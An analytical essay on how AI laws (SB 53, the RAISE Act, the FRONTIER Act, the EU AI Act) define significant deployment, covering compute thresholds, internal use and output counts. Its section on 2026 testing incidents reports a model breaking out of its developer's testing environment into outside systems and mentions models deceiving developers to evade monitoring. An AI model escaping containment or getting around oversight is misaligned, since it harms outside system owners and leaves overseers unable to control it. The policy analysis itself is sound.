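# Defining "significant deployment" of AI systems by output volume, public availability and recursive self-improvement

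## Why laws need a test for which deployments matter

In AI law and policy, deploying an AI system means putting it to use. A significant deployment is one that passes a legal test of importance, which gives the company responsible extra duties such as safety testing, reports to a regulator or approval in advance. Three possible tests concern what a company does with a system after building it: output volume (how much the system produces in a set period), public availability (whether people outside the company can use the system or download it) and recursive self-improvement (whether AI is helping to make better AI, which in turn helps more with the next round). Laws differ on whether use inside the developer's own company counts as deployment, which matters a great deal for recursive self-improvement because it can happen entirely inside the company.

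Any law that regulates only some systems needs a scope definition, a clause that ties a duty to a measurable fact, called the trigger. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, the trigger is 45 million monthly users. Platforms above that figure count as "very large", and their operators have duties that smaller rivals do not. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), a handbook for people who draft AI laws, found that legislative staff often copy definitions from one bill into another with very different aims, and that changing a few words can alter who must comply. Disagreement over such clauses also delays legislation. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of American state bills with foreign rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, found broad consensus on what frontier AI rules should look like but continuing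 disputes over key definitions and scope.

Lawmakers mostly care about risk, which is hard to measure, so laws usually use an easily measured proxy to determine what they cover. A proxy can be over-inclusive, catching cases the rule was not meant for, or under-inclusive, missing cases it was meant for. American export controls on supercomputers were both. In the 1990s the controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform each second. Ordinary commercial machines soon exceeded this threshold, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly to avoid hurting American computer makers. Later the metric became obsolete, and for several years the controls were "ineffective at best".

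### Testing the model, the developer or the deployment

A law's trigger can be a test of the model, the developer or the deployment. A model test is based on the trained system itself, such as how much computing went into it or how well it performs. A developer test is usually based on the company's revenue or spending. A deployment test is based on how the system is used, for instance how many people it reaches and who they are.

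Existing laws combine these tests. California's SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, uses both a developer test and a model test. Legislators narrowed both as the bill moved through the legislature, according to an official analysis for the California State Assembly. They raised the revenue threshold for a "large" developer from $100 million to $500 million and excluded models below the computing threshold. The EU's AI Act relies mainly on a model test, but the factors it lists for deciding whether a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" include the number of registered users, which describes the model's deployment.

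Whether a law tests the model or its deployment affects when duties begin as well as which systems they cover. A developer can estimate the computing for a training run before starting it, so a model test can impose duties before the model exists. A test based on user numbers can apply only after release. But a model test alone treats a hospital's private trial the same as a free service with a hundred million users if both use the same model, even though the consequences can differ enormously.

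### Training compute thresholds

Most laws on advanced AI have so far tested models by their training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The threshold is 10^25 operations in the EU and ten times that, 10^26, in California and New York (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*).

The legal effect of crossing a training-compute threshold varies by jurisdiction. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, since revoked, used 10^26 operations as a placeholder until the Department of Commerce wrote more detailed criteria. For general-purpose models, that threshold alone determined whether the order's reporting duties applied. (For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23.) In the EU, a model above 10^25 is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

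SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, shows how the choice between "or" and "and" can change which models a law covers. The version that the state Senate passed in May covered a model that used more than 10^26 operations *or* could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size. The performance clause widened the compute test so that a small but very capable model would still count. After objections that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced that clause with a cost condition, so that a model had to use more than 10^26 operations *and* cost more than $100 million in computing. This narrowed the compute test to keep the law from covering modest projects as computing got cheaper. In 2024 the two versions would have covered much the same models, but they would have diverged as small models improved and computing costs fell.

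Compute appealed to drafters because it is a single number that outsiders can verify and developers find hard to manipulate, and because more computing has generally produced more capable models. But a compute threshold uses compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* warns that definitions layered in this way easily drift from their purpose. The paper also explains that drafters chose 10^26 operations because the most capable models of the time had used about 5×10^25 or fewer, so the threshold marked out the next generation, whose abilities nobody had yet seen.

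### Why the thresholds have weakened

That generation has arrived, and much of it falls below the threshold. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes Claude, and adds that public estimates of the models' training compute have typically been too high. The figure covers all of training. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that this includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards. A reply to the post argues that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 operations, which would be consistent with Kaplan's "most".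 A company with one model over the threshold would still count as a regulated developer under many rules, but its smaller models could be exempt from any duty that applies model by model.

The cause is algorithmic efficiency, which improves when better training methods reach the same capability with fewer operations. The research group Epoch AI measures it by combining the trend in models' capabilities with data on how much compute each model used, then statistically separating the effect of more compute from the effect of better software. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) uses this approach and estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

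A sixfold annual gain quickly makes a fixed threshold outdated. A capability that takes C operations today takes C / 6^t after t years. One that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 1.7×10^25 after one year, 2.8×10^24 after two and 5×10^23 after three. The two-year figure is well under the EU's threshold. The sixfold figure is an uncertain average, and the rate may not hold. But even at threefold a year, the same capability would fall below the EU's threshold in a little over two years.

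*RTFB: California Bills AB 1 and SB 27* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that AB 1, a California bill introduced in December 2026, would lower the state's threshold from 10^26 to 10^25. At sixfold a year, a tenfold cut offsets about fifteen months of progress. California enacted the 10^26 threshold in September 2025, so the new one would roughly restore the original coverage, which would then start to shrink again.

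Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, think a threshold of 10^25 operations is already too high for some purposes. SB 27, introduced alongside AB 1, would among other things make large developers wait before using a new model above that threshold for their own AI research. Lifland and colleagues judge that a newly trained model below the threshold can probably outperform the older, larger models still available during a wait of several months. A company could then comply and lose very little. They support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors, so their criticism is harder to dismiss than an opponent's would be.

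The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, but updating a threshold is slower under American law. An agency normally has to publish a proposed change, take public comments and respond to them, which can take several months to several years. At sixfold a year, a threshold that took two years to adopt would be out of date by a factor of 36 on the day it took effect. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, courts also no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so an agency that wants to update a definition is much safer legally if the legislature has explicitly told it to. California's legislators instead removed from SB 53 the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, and replaced it with an annual report with recommendations to the Legislature.

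Compute is still a useful guide. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a company's total stock of computing remains informative even when the size of a single training run is not. But regulators can no longer assume that a model below the compute threshold is an ordinary one. According to the findings in an Illinois measure on frontier AI, as published by the Illinois General Assembly, models from smaller companies or models behind the frontier may in future pose "significant catastrophic risk" and need further legislation.

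### Three criteria and the harms they track

If the size of the training run no longer distinguishes the models that matter, one response is to look at what companies do with them.

Output volume tracks the scale of a system's effects. A flaw that appears once in a million responses would probably be rare or absent in a small trial, but it would appear about a thousand times a day in a service that gives a billion responses a day.

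Developers have less control over who uses an AI system as it becomes more available to the public. They have the least control over open-weight models, because anyone can download the model's learned numerical parameters and run it without the developer's knowledge.

The recursive self-improvement criterion tracks how fast capabilities grow, because AI systems could improve their successors faster than people can test or understand them.

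Recursive self-improvement is the newest of the three criteria in legislation, and opinion on it has moved fastest. Kaplan writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles for frontier AI legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, a company that the limits would bind. AB 1 would treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk in its own right.

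*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* argues that the context of deployment does not usually reveal enough about risk to serve as a legal test by itself. It accepts that some models do harm in proportion to their number of users, and that a model reserved for government agencies creates different risks from one open to the public. The objection is serious, and for user counts it seems right. A recipe assistant with fifty million users is less worrying than a capable hacking system with fifty, but a law that looked only at user counts would treat the recipe assistant as the greater concern.

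The objection is weaker for recursive self-improvement, where the danger comes from the use itself. Suppose a company trains a model with 9×10^24 operations, never sells it, and runs thousands of copies continuously to design its successor. The model falls below every compute threshold in the EU, California and New York, and it has no customers or public release. Only a test based on what the copies are doing would identify it.

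### The standing of the phrase "significant deployment"

"Significant deployment" has no settled legal meaning. As of December 2026, a search found no statute, bill or model act that defines it by output volume, public availability and recursive self-improvement together. The three criteria appear separately, in texts written for different purposes.

The closest thing to a common source is a pair of model acts, draft statutes for legislators to borrow from, by the Center for AI Policy, a nonpartisan research organisation in Washington. In its *Release* on the 2024 draft, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, the Center hopes for laws that govern both "the development and deployment" of advanced systems. According to Mowshowitz's clause-by-clause review, *RTFB: On the New Proposed CAIP AI Bill*, the draft sorted AI systems into tiers of concern, initially placing anything under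 10^24 operations in the lowest. Once a system reached the "high-concern" tier, the draft required separate permits for hardware, training, possession of model weights and deployment.

The permit rules include parts of all three criteria. A deployment permit covered the final version of a model and a specific set of users, and a developer who substantially changed either had to apply again. Officials deciding on a weights permit were to consider how dangerous the weights were and how well the applicant could keep them from people without permits. For a deployment permit, they were to consider the danger that the system could itself advance AI capabilities. These provisions affected whether a developer got a permit, but the system's tier alone determined whether the developer needed one, and every high-concern system required permits.

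The Center for AI Policy's 2025 version, the Responsible AI Act, shifted its focus further towards the developer. The Center's *Model Legislation* (2025) bases permits on independent private audits. According to the accompanying announcement, the act exempts developers who spend less than $1 billion on training and those who make narrow AI with limited applications. A company that isn't exempt would need an auditor's validation before it could receive a deployment permit.

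Mowshowitz, who was broadly sympathetic to the 2024 draft, could see why a substantially changed model should need a new permit but wondered how the same rule would apply to a user base. A service that grows by 10% a month will go from ten thousand users to ten million in about six years, which is plainly a substantial change, even though no single month's growth looks substantial. A workable rule would need a numerical threshold, a unit of measurement and a period over which to measure growth.

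## What counts as deployment, and whether use inside a company does

A law has to define what counts as deployment before it can measure how large a deployment is. If a company gives a newly trained model to two thousand of its own engineers in January and opens it to customers a year later, in ordinary speech it deployed the model when the engineers got it. Under California's SB 53, the company did not deploy the model until customers got access, so any duty that begins with deployment begins a year later.

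### "Available to a third party"

SB 53 defines deploying as making a frontier model "available to a third party", who may then use, modify or copy it, or combine it with other software. The one exception is access whose "primary purpose" is to develop or evaluate the model. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, has the same definition and exception. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July, adds only that the access must take place in interstate or foreign commerce.

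Employees are not third parties, so a company can use its own model as heavily as it likes without deploying it. A single outside customer is enough for deployment, so a release to selected customers counts just as a public launch does. None of the three texts defines "third party", which leaves it unclear whether contractors and sister companies count.

The main duty that depends on this definition is the transparency report, which all three texts require a developer to publish no later than the day it deploys a new frontier model. A model that stays inside the company never needs one. Without the exception for evaluation, a developer that sent a model to an outside laboratory for safety tests would have to publish the report when it handed the model over, before the tests had produced any results.

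Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since revised the July bill she led with the Republican Jay Obernolte. Comparing the revision with two rival bills as of 4 December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that it sets no binding federal safety standards and, like its rivals, leaves stronger state laws in place. The July version, by contrast, would have barred states from imposing new obligations on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and was aimed at laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. Under the revision, a state could still define deployment more broadly than Congress does.

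An April 2025 review of more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union found that in most of them "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release. Some definitions explicitly included internal use. Courts might not read the word that broadly, however, and SB 53, enacted five months later, ruled out the wider reading in California. California's vetoed SB 1047 avoided the problem by regulating use directly. It would have barred developers from using a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, except to train or evaluate it.

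The two rivals to the FRONTIER Act differ on whether they cover models used only inside a company. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, so a model it never released would not need that approval. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three House members, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before "internal or external deployment", as Hashim and colleagues put it.

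### The European Union's two phrases

The EU's AI Act uses two phrases where the American texts use "deploy". "Placing on the market" means first supplying an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market in the course of business, whether for payment or free. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for its first use in the EU, either to someone else or for the supplier's own use.

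The second phrase plainly includes internal use, but it applies to AI systems, not general-purpose models. A model is the trained network, while a system is the finished tool built around it, such as a coding assistant. The Act's systemic-risk duties apply to models. A company that builds a coding assistant for its own staff in Dublin has put a system into service. However, the heaviest duties on systems apply to listed high-risk uses such as hiring, and writing software is not on the list.

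It is debatable whether the Act covers a model that its developer keeps in-house. The articles support the case against coverage. They impose duties on a "provider", which for models means someone who places one on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, and another article excludes research and testing before market release.

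The case for covering internal use rests on recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles. Under this recital, the duties on models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. This implies that the duties can apply when an internal process is essential to such a product or service, or when it affects people's rights.

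The reverse reading works well in clear cases, such as a model that screens the company's job applicants, which affects their rights, or one that drafts every reply the company's support desk sends, which is essential to a service. It is much harder to apply to a model that writes most of the code for a public chatbot, since the company could in principle have hired people to write it. A model that staff use only for research into its successor would probably fall outside the Act on either reading, even if the successor later became the company's main product. The narrower reading looks somewhat stronger, because a recital can guide how courts read an article but cannot create a duty that the articles lack.

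The dispute matters less for a model already on sale, because its provider must assess systemic risks from the model's development and use as well as its marketing. That duty is broad enough to cover use by the provider's own staff. The uncertainty is greatest for models that the company has not yet released or will never release.

### Duties that reach internal use anyway

Internal use is still regulated when the definition of deployment excludes it. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act all define catastrophic risk to include risk from a developer's "use" of a model as well as from its deployment, and each imposes separate duties on internal use. Most of these duties apply to "large" developers, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and send the government regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

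| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework covers the decision to use a model internally | If the use is extensive | If the use is extensive | For any internal use |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months | Every three months | Every three months |
| A different schedule for the summaries | Developer may set a reasonable one | Regulator must agree | Regulator must agree |
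| Loss of control of a model is reportable | Only if it causes death or injury | Only if it causes death or injury | Always |
| Regular outside assessment of internal use | Not required | Not required | At least every six months, for the largest developers |

The penalties differ too. In New York, a large developer that failed to send a summary could be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. The July federal text sets the same maximum but counts each day as a separate violation, so a summary that arrived 90 days late could cost up to $90 million.

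New York and the July federal text also forbid a large developer to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. The word "operate" covers internal use. But the statement mostly lists the company's owners and contacts, so a regulator would learn from it that the developer exists but little about what its models are doing.

The FRONTIER Act's emergency power goes furthest. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days, and the Secretary could renew a final order only on a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court.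 The power would apply to every frontier developer, regardless of revenue.

Most of the other duties depend on revenue. New York and California both set the revenue threshold for a "large" developer at $500 million a year. The July federal text sets a lower figure, $50 million over three years, and adds a spending test of $1 billion. A laboratory that was funded by investors and sold nothing would fall below all of these revenue thresholds, however much it spent. It would owe no summaries of internal-use risk, even though its models were used only internally.

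*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) identifies three gaps in American and EU rules as they stood in 2025. One is the ambiguity of scope already described, and another is that rules tend to assess a system at a single point in time, while a company can keep changing the systems it uses internally. The July FRONTIER Act has the second weakness because it defines a "substantial modification" to include a significant change in how a model "is deployed", such as a new feature. If engineers gave an internal model new tools every week, no change would meet that definition, because the model was never deployed. The bill partly makes up for this by requiring the largest developers to retain an outside assessor continuously.

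Regulators still know much less than companies do about what happens inside those companies. Quarterly summaries narrow this gap only a little. A developer must summarize "any assessment" of internal-use risk, so the regulator sees a shortened version of work that the developer chose, carried out and wrote up. The July bill's outside assessors would be a much better remedy because they would have access to unredacted records and to staff, but they would cover only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

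### The case for counting internal use

Lawmakers attach testing and reporting duties to deployment because a model in use can do serious harm that a model in storage cannot. The argument for treating internal use as deployment starts from this purpose, which hardly anyone disputes.

The argument holds only if a model can do such harm without outside customers. Kwon and Casper point to high-stakes uses inside companies, such as automating research and handling sensitive proprietary data. For this work, a model may need access that no customer's copy would have, such as to the company's training code or servers. New York's legislators evidently thought the danger was real, since the RAISE Act requires large developers to manage the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" during internal use.

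Companies use new models internally before releasing them, if only to finish and test them, but the length of this interval varies. A duty that starts at release misses very little if the interval is a week. If it is a year, the public report describes a model that the company has already been using for a year and may have replaced internally with something stronger. The practical importance of the whole argument therefore depends on the length of the interval, which outsiders can rarely check.

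The last premise is that internal use does not put a company under the ordinary pressures that a public product does. Customers complain about a public product and researchers probe it, but when a fault appears in an internal model, the company decides who else hears about it. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders that AI companies had "not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models" (ARI, 2026).

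If these premises hold, some duties, though not necessarily all, should begin when internal use does. A transparency report lists details such as a model's release date and the languages it supports, which would be pointless for a model with no customers. The premises do support risk assessment before heavy internal use, prompt incident reports and confidential notice to a regulator. A legislature can require all of these without changing the third-party definition, as SB 53's quarterly summaries show. The drawback is that legislators have to remember to cover internal use each time they write a new duty. If "deploy" included internal use, they would have to remember to exempt it where a duty shouldn't apply.

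### Objections, and the 2026 testing incidents

Companies worry about disclosure because an account of what an unreleased model can do, and what staff use it for, would be valuable to competitors and foreign governments. Confidential filing addresses much of this concern. The RAISE Act exempts the summaries from New York's public-records law and restricts which officials may see them. The July FRONTIER Act lets a developer postpone publishing its transparency report when it deploys a model under security-related confidentiality obligations, as long as the government receives the report immediately.

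Some risk remains, because every additional reader of a confidential file makes a leak more likely. New York's regulator may pass the summaries to other government bodies, and the July federal text would let any state attorney general opt in to receive them. That could put descriptions of unreleased models in dozens of offices, few of which have experience protecting secrets of this kind. A drafter who took the objection seriously would keep the summaries but limit who receives them.

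The burden on ordinary research is a better reason for a narrow definition. Developers produce many partly trained versions of a model, and researchers constantly run them to see whether training is working. If each of those runs counted as a deployment, a single project might generate hundreds of filings about models nobody would use. SB 53 and the RAISE Act deal with this through the word "extensively". They require a large developer to describe how it reviews risks before it deploys a model or uses it extensively within the company, but neither defines the word. Extensive use surely includes two thousand engineers using a model daily and surely excludes ten researchers testing it for an afternoon. In cases between these, the developer decides, at least until a regulator or a court disagrees. Quarterly summaries are easier on researchers, because the company files four a year however many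 experiments it runs.

A model used only by staff can still harm outsiders if it can act on computer networks. A further objection is that such a model has no outside user to harm, and that if it gives bad advice, the company that built it suffers the harm and has every reason to fix it. This is a fair point about bad advice, but the summer of 2026 showed that it does not hold for models with network access, when models under test entered real outside systems. In a July press release from the Office of Rep. Trahan, Representative Erin Houchin described a system that "broke out of its own developer's testing environment" and reached other systems it was never meant to touch. The developer was OpenAI, and the case became known as the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident (Hugging Face hosts AI models and data online). The owners of outside systems in such cases are not users of the model, and the developer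 has no customer relationship with them through which to limit the damage.

Legislators responded quickly. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported on a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models. A month later, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add containment language to the FRONTIER Act, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). The letter from ARI and its allies cited the incidents as a reason to examine models more closely before companies deploy them "both internally and externally".

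The incidents show that a model without outside users can still harm outsiders, but they are weaker support for the letter's remedy. The intrusions happened during testing, which comes before deployment even on a definition that includes internal use. A rule requiring more tests before internal deployment would, on its own, lead to more of that activity. Subramanyam's approach fits the facts better because containment concerns the conditions under which a company runs a model, such as whether the test machines can reach the internet. Those conditions matter whether the company calls the activity testing or deployment.

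The state laws' reporting rules would also miss many such incidents. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, loss of control of a model is a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. If a model under test broke into another company's servers and caused damage that took $5 million to repair, neither law would require a report, unless the model had also deceived its developer to get around monitoring in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk. The July FRONTIER Act drops the injury condition, so any loss of control of a frontier model would have to be reported within 72 hours. That change would do more to get the 2026 incidents reported than a new definition of "deploy" would.

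### Four hard cases

Suppose a developer hires an outside firm to rebuild its billing software and gives the firm's programmers access to an unreleased model. The firm is a separate company and will use the model, so on a literal reading of the American definition the developer has deployed it and must publish a report. The exception for developing or evaluating the model doesn't cover work on billing software. It may not even cover a contractor who uses the model for AI research, because it applies to work on "the" frontier model being shared, and the contractor may be building a different one.

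Legislators probably didn't mean one contractor's login to have the same effect as a product launch. A court might treat contractors who work under the developer's direction as part of the developer. The July FRONTIER Act offers a little support for this, since its audit provisions group a developer's contractors with its employees. But a broad exemption for contractors would be easy to abuse, because a company could call almost any business partner a contractor. A sensible clause would exempt people who use the model only on the developer's behalf and under its security controls.

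Many AI developers belong to larger corporate groups. If a developer lets 50,000 employees of its parent company use an unreleased model, whether this legally counts as deployment depends on whether the parent is a third party. SB 53 and the RAISE Act define "affiliate", but they use the term to add up a group's revenue, not to explain who counts as a third party. On a literal reading, the developer has deployed the model, because the parent is a separate legal entity. If a corporate group were instead treated as a single party, a conglomerate could use a model in dozens of its businesses without deploying it, until one of them offered the model to its own customers.

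The July federal text defines an affiliate as an entity that controls, or is controlled by, another "through an intermediary". Read literally, this excludes a subsidiary that the parent owns directly. The California and New York definitions avoid this problem by covering both direct and indirect control.

When a developer gives a model to a government institute or a security firm for safety tests, the evaluation exception clearly applies. The exception is harder to apply when a partner has two purposes. For example, a developer might offer an early version to 300 businesses, ask them for feedback, and let them use it in their daily work. The developer may mainly want the feedback, while the businesses mainly want the work done. None of the three texts specifies whose purpose is the primary one. How the partners use the model is better evidence than the label on the contract, and 300 firms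 that rely on a model every day are using it and not only testing it. A partner's purpose can also change over time, so a drafter might put an end date on the exception or require the partner to stop using the model when the tests are over.

**A model used only by staff for a year.** The company in the opening example never gave its model to a third party during the first year, so it published no transparency report. If the model was above the states' compute threshold and the company was above their revenue threshold, California and New York would each receive about four confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. Two thousand engineers would surely count as extensive use, so the company would also have had to follow its own published framework when deciding to begin that use. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a company in the largest tier would face at least two outside assessments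 in the same year. The SAFE AI Act would require government tests before any engineer used the model. In the EU, the duties on models would probably not apply unless the engineers' work was essential to a product or affected people's rights.

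## Counting outputs and users

SB 53 and the RAISE Act largely leave developers to judge when they are using a model "extensively" inside the company. A numerical threshold would remove that judgment and could also separate large public services from small ones. But drafters would have to choose what to measure, and the main candidates are tokens, responses, agent actions, inference compute and users. The choice matters because a week's work by one AI system can look large by one measure and small by another.

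### What to count

Tokens are the easiest unit to count, because companies that host models usually charge business customers by the token and so keep exact logs. The host may be the developer or a cloud company that runs the model for the developer. Outsiders have to rely on the host's figure for the total.

The total can also rise for reasons that have little to do with use. A reasoning model writes out long working before it answers, and the user typically sees only a summary of it or nothing at all. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Google's Gemini Flash 2.5, a 2025 reasoning model, used about 17 times more tokens than the previous version, according to The Decoder's *Google processed nearly one quadrillion tokens in June, doubling May’s total*. A service that switched to the new version could cross a threshold of ten times its former volume without gaining any customers.

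Tokens also vary in size. Developers use different tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens, so a page that comes to 1,000 tokens for one model might come to 1,300 for another. A law could count characters instead, although that would not work for images or sound. The law would also have to specify whether to count input as well as output. If a lawyer pastes in a 300-page contract and asks for a one-line answer, the input is well over 100,000 tokens and the output is perhaps thirty, plus any hidden reasoning.

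Counting responses avoids these problems, since each answer counts once however much work went into producing it. The company that runs a chat service can count its responses exactly, and outsiders can estimate market shares from panels of users. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports such estimates by the measurement firm Comscore for seven AI assistants in the United States. ChatGPT received an estimated 50% of prompts in June 2026 and Gemini 30%, but Comscore did not disclose the size of its panels or the margin of error.

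Counting responses is a poor way to measure the output of agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. An agent that spends six hours rewriting a company's payroll software and then reports back has given one response, while a chatbot that suggests a recipe six times has given six.

For agents, a better unit is the action, which can be a command the agent runs, a file it changes, a message it sends or a payment it makes. Actions affect the world directly, so they are more closely tied to harm than words are. The company whose software carries them out can log them, but it is often the developer's customer, and the developer may see only part of what happens. Actions also vary even more than tokens in how much they do. An agent can send 10,000 emails in 10,000 actions, or write a short script and send them all with one command.

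Inference compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to run a trained model. As a rough rule, each token takes two operations for every parameter the model uses, so a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs about 2×10^11 operations per token. The count includes all hidden reasoning, as it should if the aim is to measure how much work a model does. A regulator can check the developer's figure against a data-centre operator's estimate, which can be calculated from the number of chips, their speed and the hours they run. But if a developer halves the operations needed per token, its count halves even though its output stays the same. The same chips can also be used for both inference and training, so the operations used for each have to be separated.

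Legislators have mostly preferred to count users, a measure that is easier to explain to voters and shows how many people a fault could reach. But companies see accounts and devices rather than people. One person may have three accounts, a family may share one, and some services don't require a login. A user count also doesn't measure how much each person uses the system, and it excludes work that agents do without an outside user.

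### How large the largest services are

ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users at the start of November 2026, according to Adam Fry, who runs OpenAI's consumer products (Sina, *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据*, 2026). That was up from 900 million in February. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* reported in December that more than 100 million users pay. Google's Gemini app passed one billion monthly users in October, up from 650 million a year earlier.

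ChatGPT's lead is probably larger than these figures suggest. Someone who opens an app once in October counts as a monthly user for October but as a weekly user in only one of its weeks, so a service's monthly count is normally higher than its weekly count. A law that set a user threshold without specifying the period would let each company choose the more convenient count.

Google also publishes token counts. According to Rijo, its APIs, which let other companies' software use Google's models, handled 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025 and nearly 32 billion a minute one year later. The newer figure is about 46 trillion tokens a day.

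In autumn 2025 Google gave a much larger figure for all its AI products and interfaces, more than 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argues that this number mostly reflects computing effort, not real usage. Google's API traffic at that time was 7 billion tokens a minute, or about 300 trillion a month, so counting all products instead of only the API made its volume more than four times as large.

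An app's user count can also be a misleading measure of how many people use a particular model. Since 9 October free Gemini accounts have had access only to Flash-Lite, and the newer Gemini 4 Argon is available to consumers only on paid plans. Even if an app has a billion users, only a small minority of them may have access to its strongest model. If a law's duties concern a model, the count has to be for that model, not the app.

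### Why volume might track risk

The case for a volume threshold comes from a simple formula:

Expected harm = number of outputs × rate of harmful outputs × severity of each harm

Suppose that one response in ten million causes serious harm, for example by giving medical advice that puts someone in hospital. A service that gives one billion responses a day would then cause serious harm 100 times a day, and one that gives one million would do so once every ten days. Halving the rate of harm would prevent 50 cases a day at the large service and one every twenty days at the small one. If the safety work costs about the same at both, it would prevent a thousand times as many cases at the large service.

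Volume also affects how developers can find a fault. A harm that occurs once in ten million responses has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a trial of one million. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than that, a developer would need about 30 million responses in a row without the harm (in general, about three divided by the rate). The large service produces that many responses in 43 minutes, and the small one takes a month. A law could therefore reasonably require very large services to monitor their live output for rare faults, since a trial before release would probably miss them and evidence builds up quickly afterwards.

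This assumes that the two services have the same rate of harm and that the harms are about equally severe, and neither assumption is safe. If the small service offered companionship to distressed teenagers and one response in 10,000 did serious harm, its million responses would do as much harm as the other service's billion. Rates could easily differ that much between uses, because rates depend heavily on who the user is and what the user does with the answer.

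### Where a count of outputs fails

Differences in severity are a bigger problem, since a single output can sometimes do catastrophic harm. If each serious harm at the large service costs $10,000 on average, the service's expected harm is $1 million a day. A hacking system that gives 10,000 responses a day would have the same expected harm, with one hundred-thousandth of the volume, if one response in 100 million led to an attack costing $10 billion. Such an attack would happen about once every 27 years, so in almost every year a regulator would see no harm and might well conclude that the system was safe.

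The formula still works in this example, but the number of outputs can no longer substitute for the whole product. In other cases even the multiplication fails. If one response contains a workable method for making a dangerous pathogen, the person who gets it can copy it and pass it on, so the next thousand responses with the same method add much less harm than the first.

Developers already release some of their most capable models to very few people. On 28 October 2026, Alphabet announced that the Gemini app had a billion users, and Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon. Chief executive Sundar Pichai called Carbon Google's strongest frontier model, but the company at first restricted it to a group of trusted cyber defenders. By number of users, Carbon would have been one of Google's smallest deployments that day.

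A large internal project can also have no outside users at all. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* If each agent wrote 50 tokens a second without a break, the total would be:

10,000 agents × 88 hours × 3,600 seconds × 50 tokens = 158.4 billion tokens

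The speed is an assumption, and agents often pause while other programs run, so the real total could be quite different. But Google's APIs handle 158 billion tokens in about five minutes. A project like this one would therefore fall far below a token threshold meant for the largest public services, and it would have no public users.

Google's figure covers tokens processed, which normally includes those a model reads, while the 158 billion covers only those the agents wrote. Agents also reread their instructions and earlier work. If each one read twenty tokens for every token it wrote, the total would be 3.3 trillion, which is still less than two hours of Google's API traffic. A drafter who chose "processed" instead of "written" would raise the count 21-fold, but the project would still look small.

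The project's inference compute would not stand out either. By the rule of thumb above, writing 158 billion tokens with a model that uses 100 billion parameters takes about 3×10^22 operations, or 0.3% of the EU's threshold for training a model.

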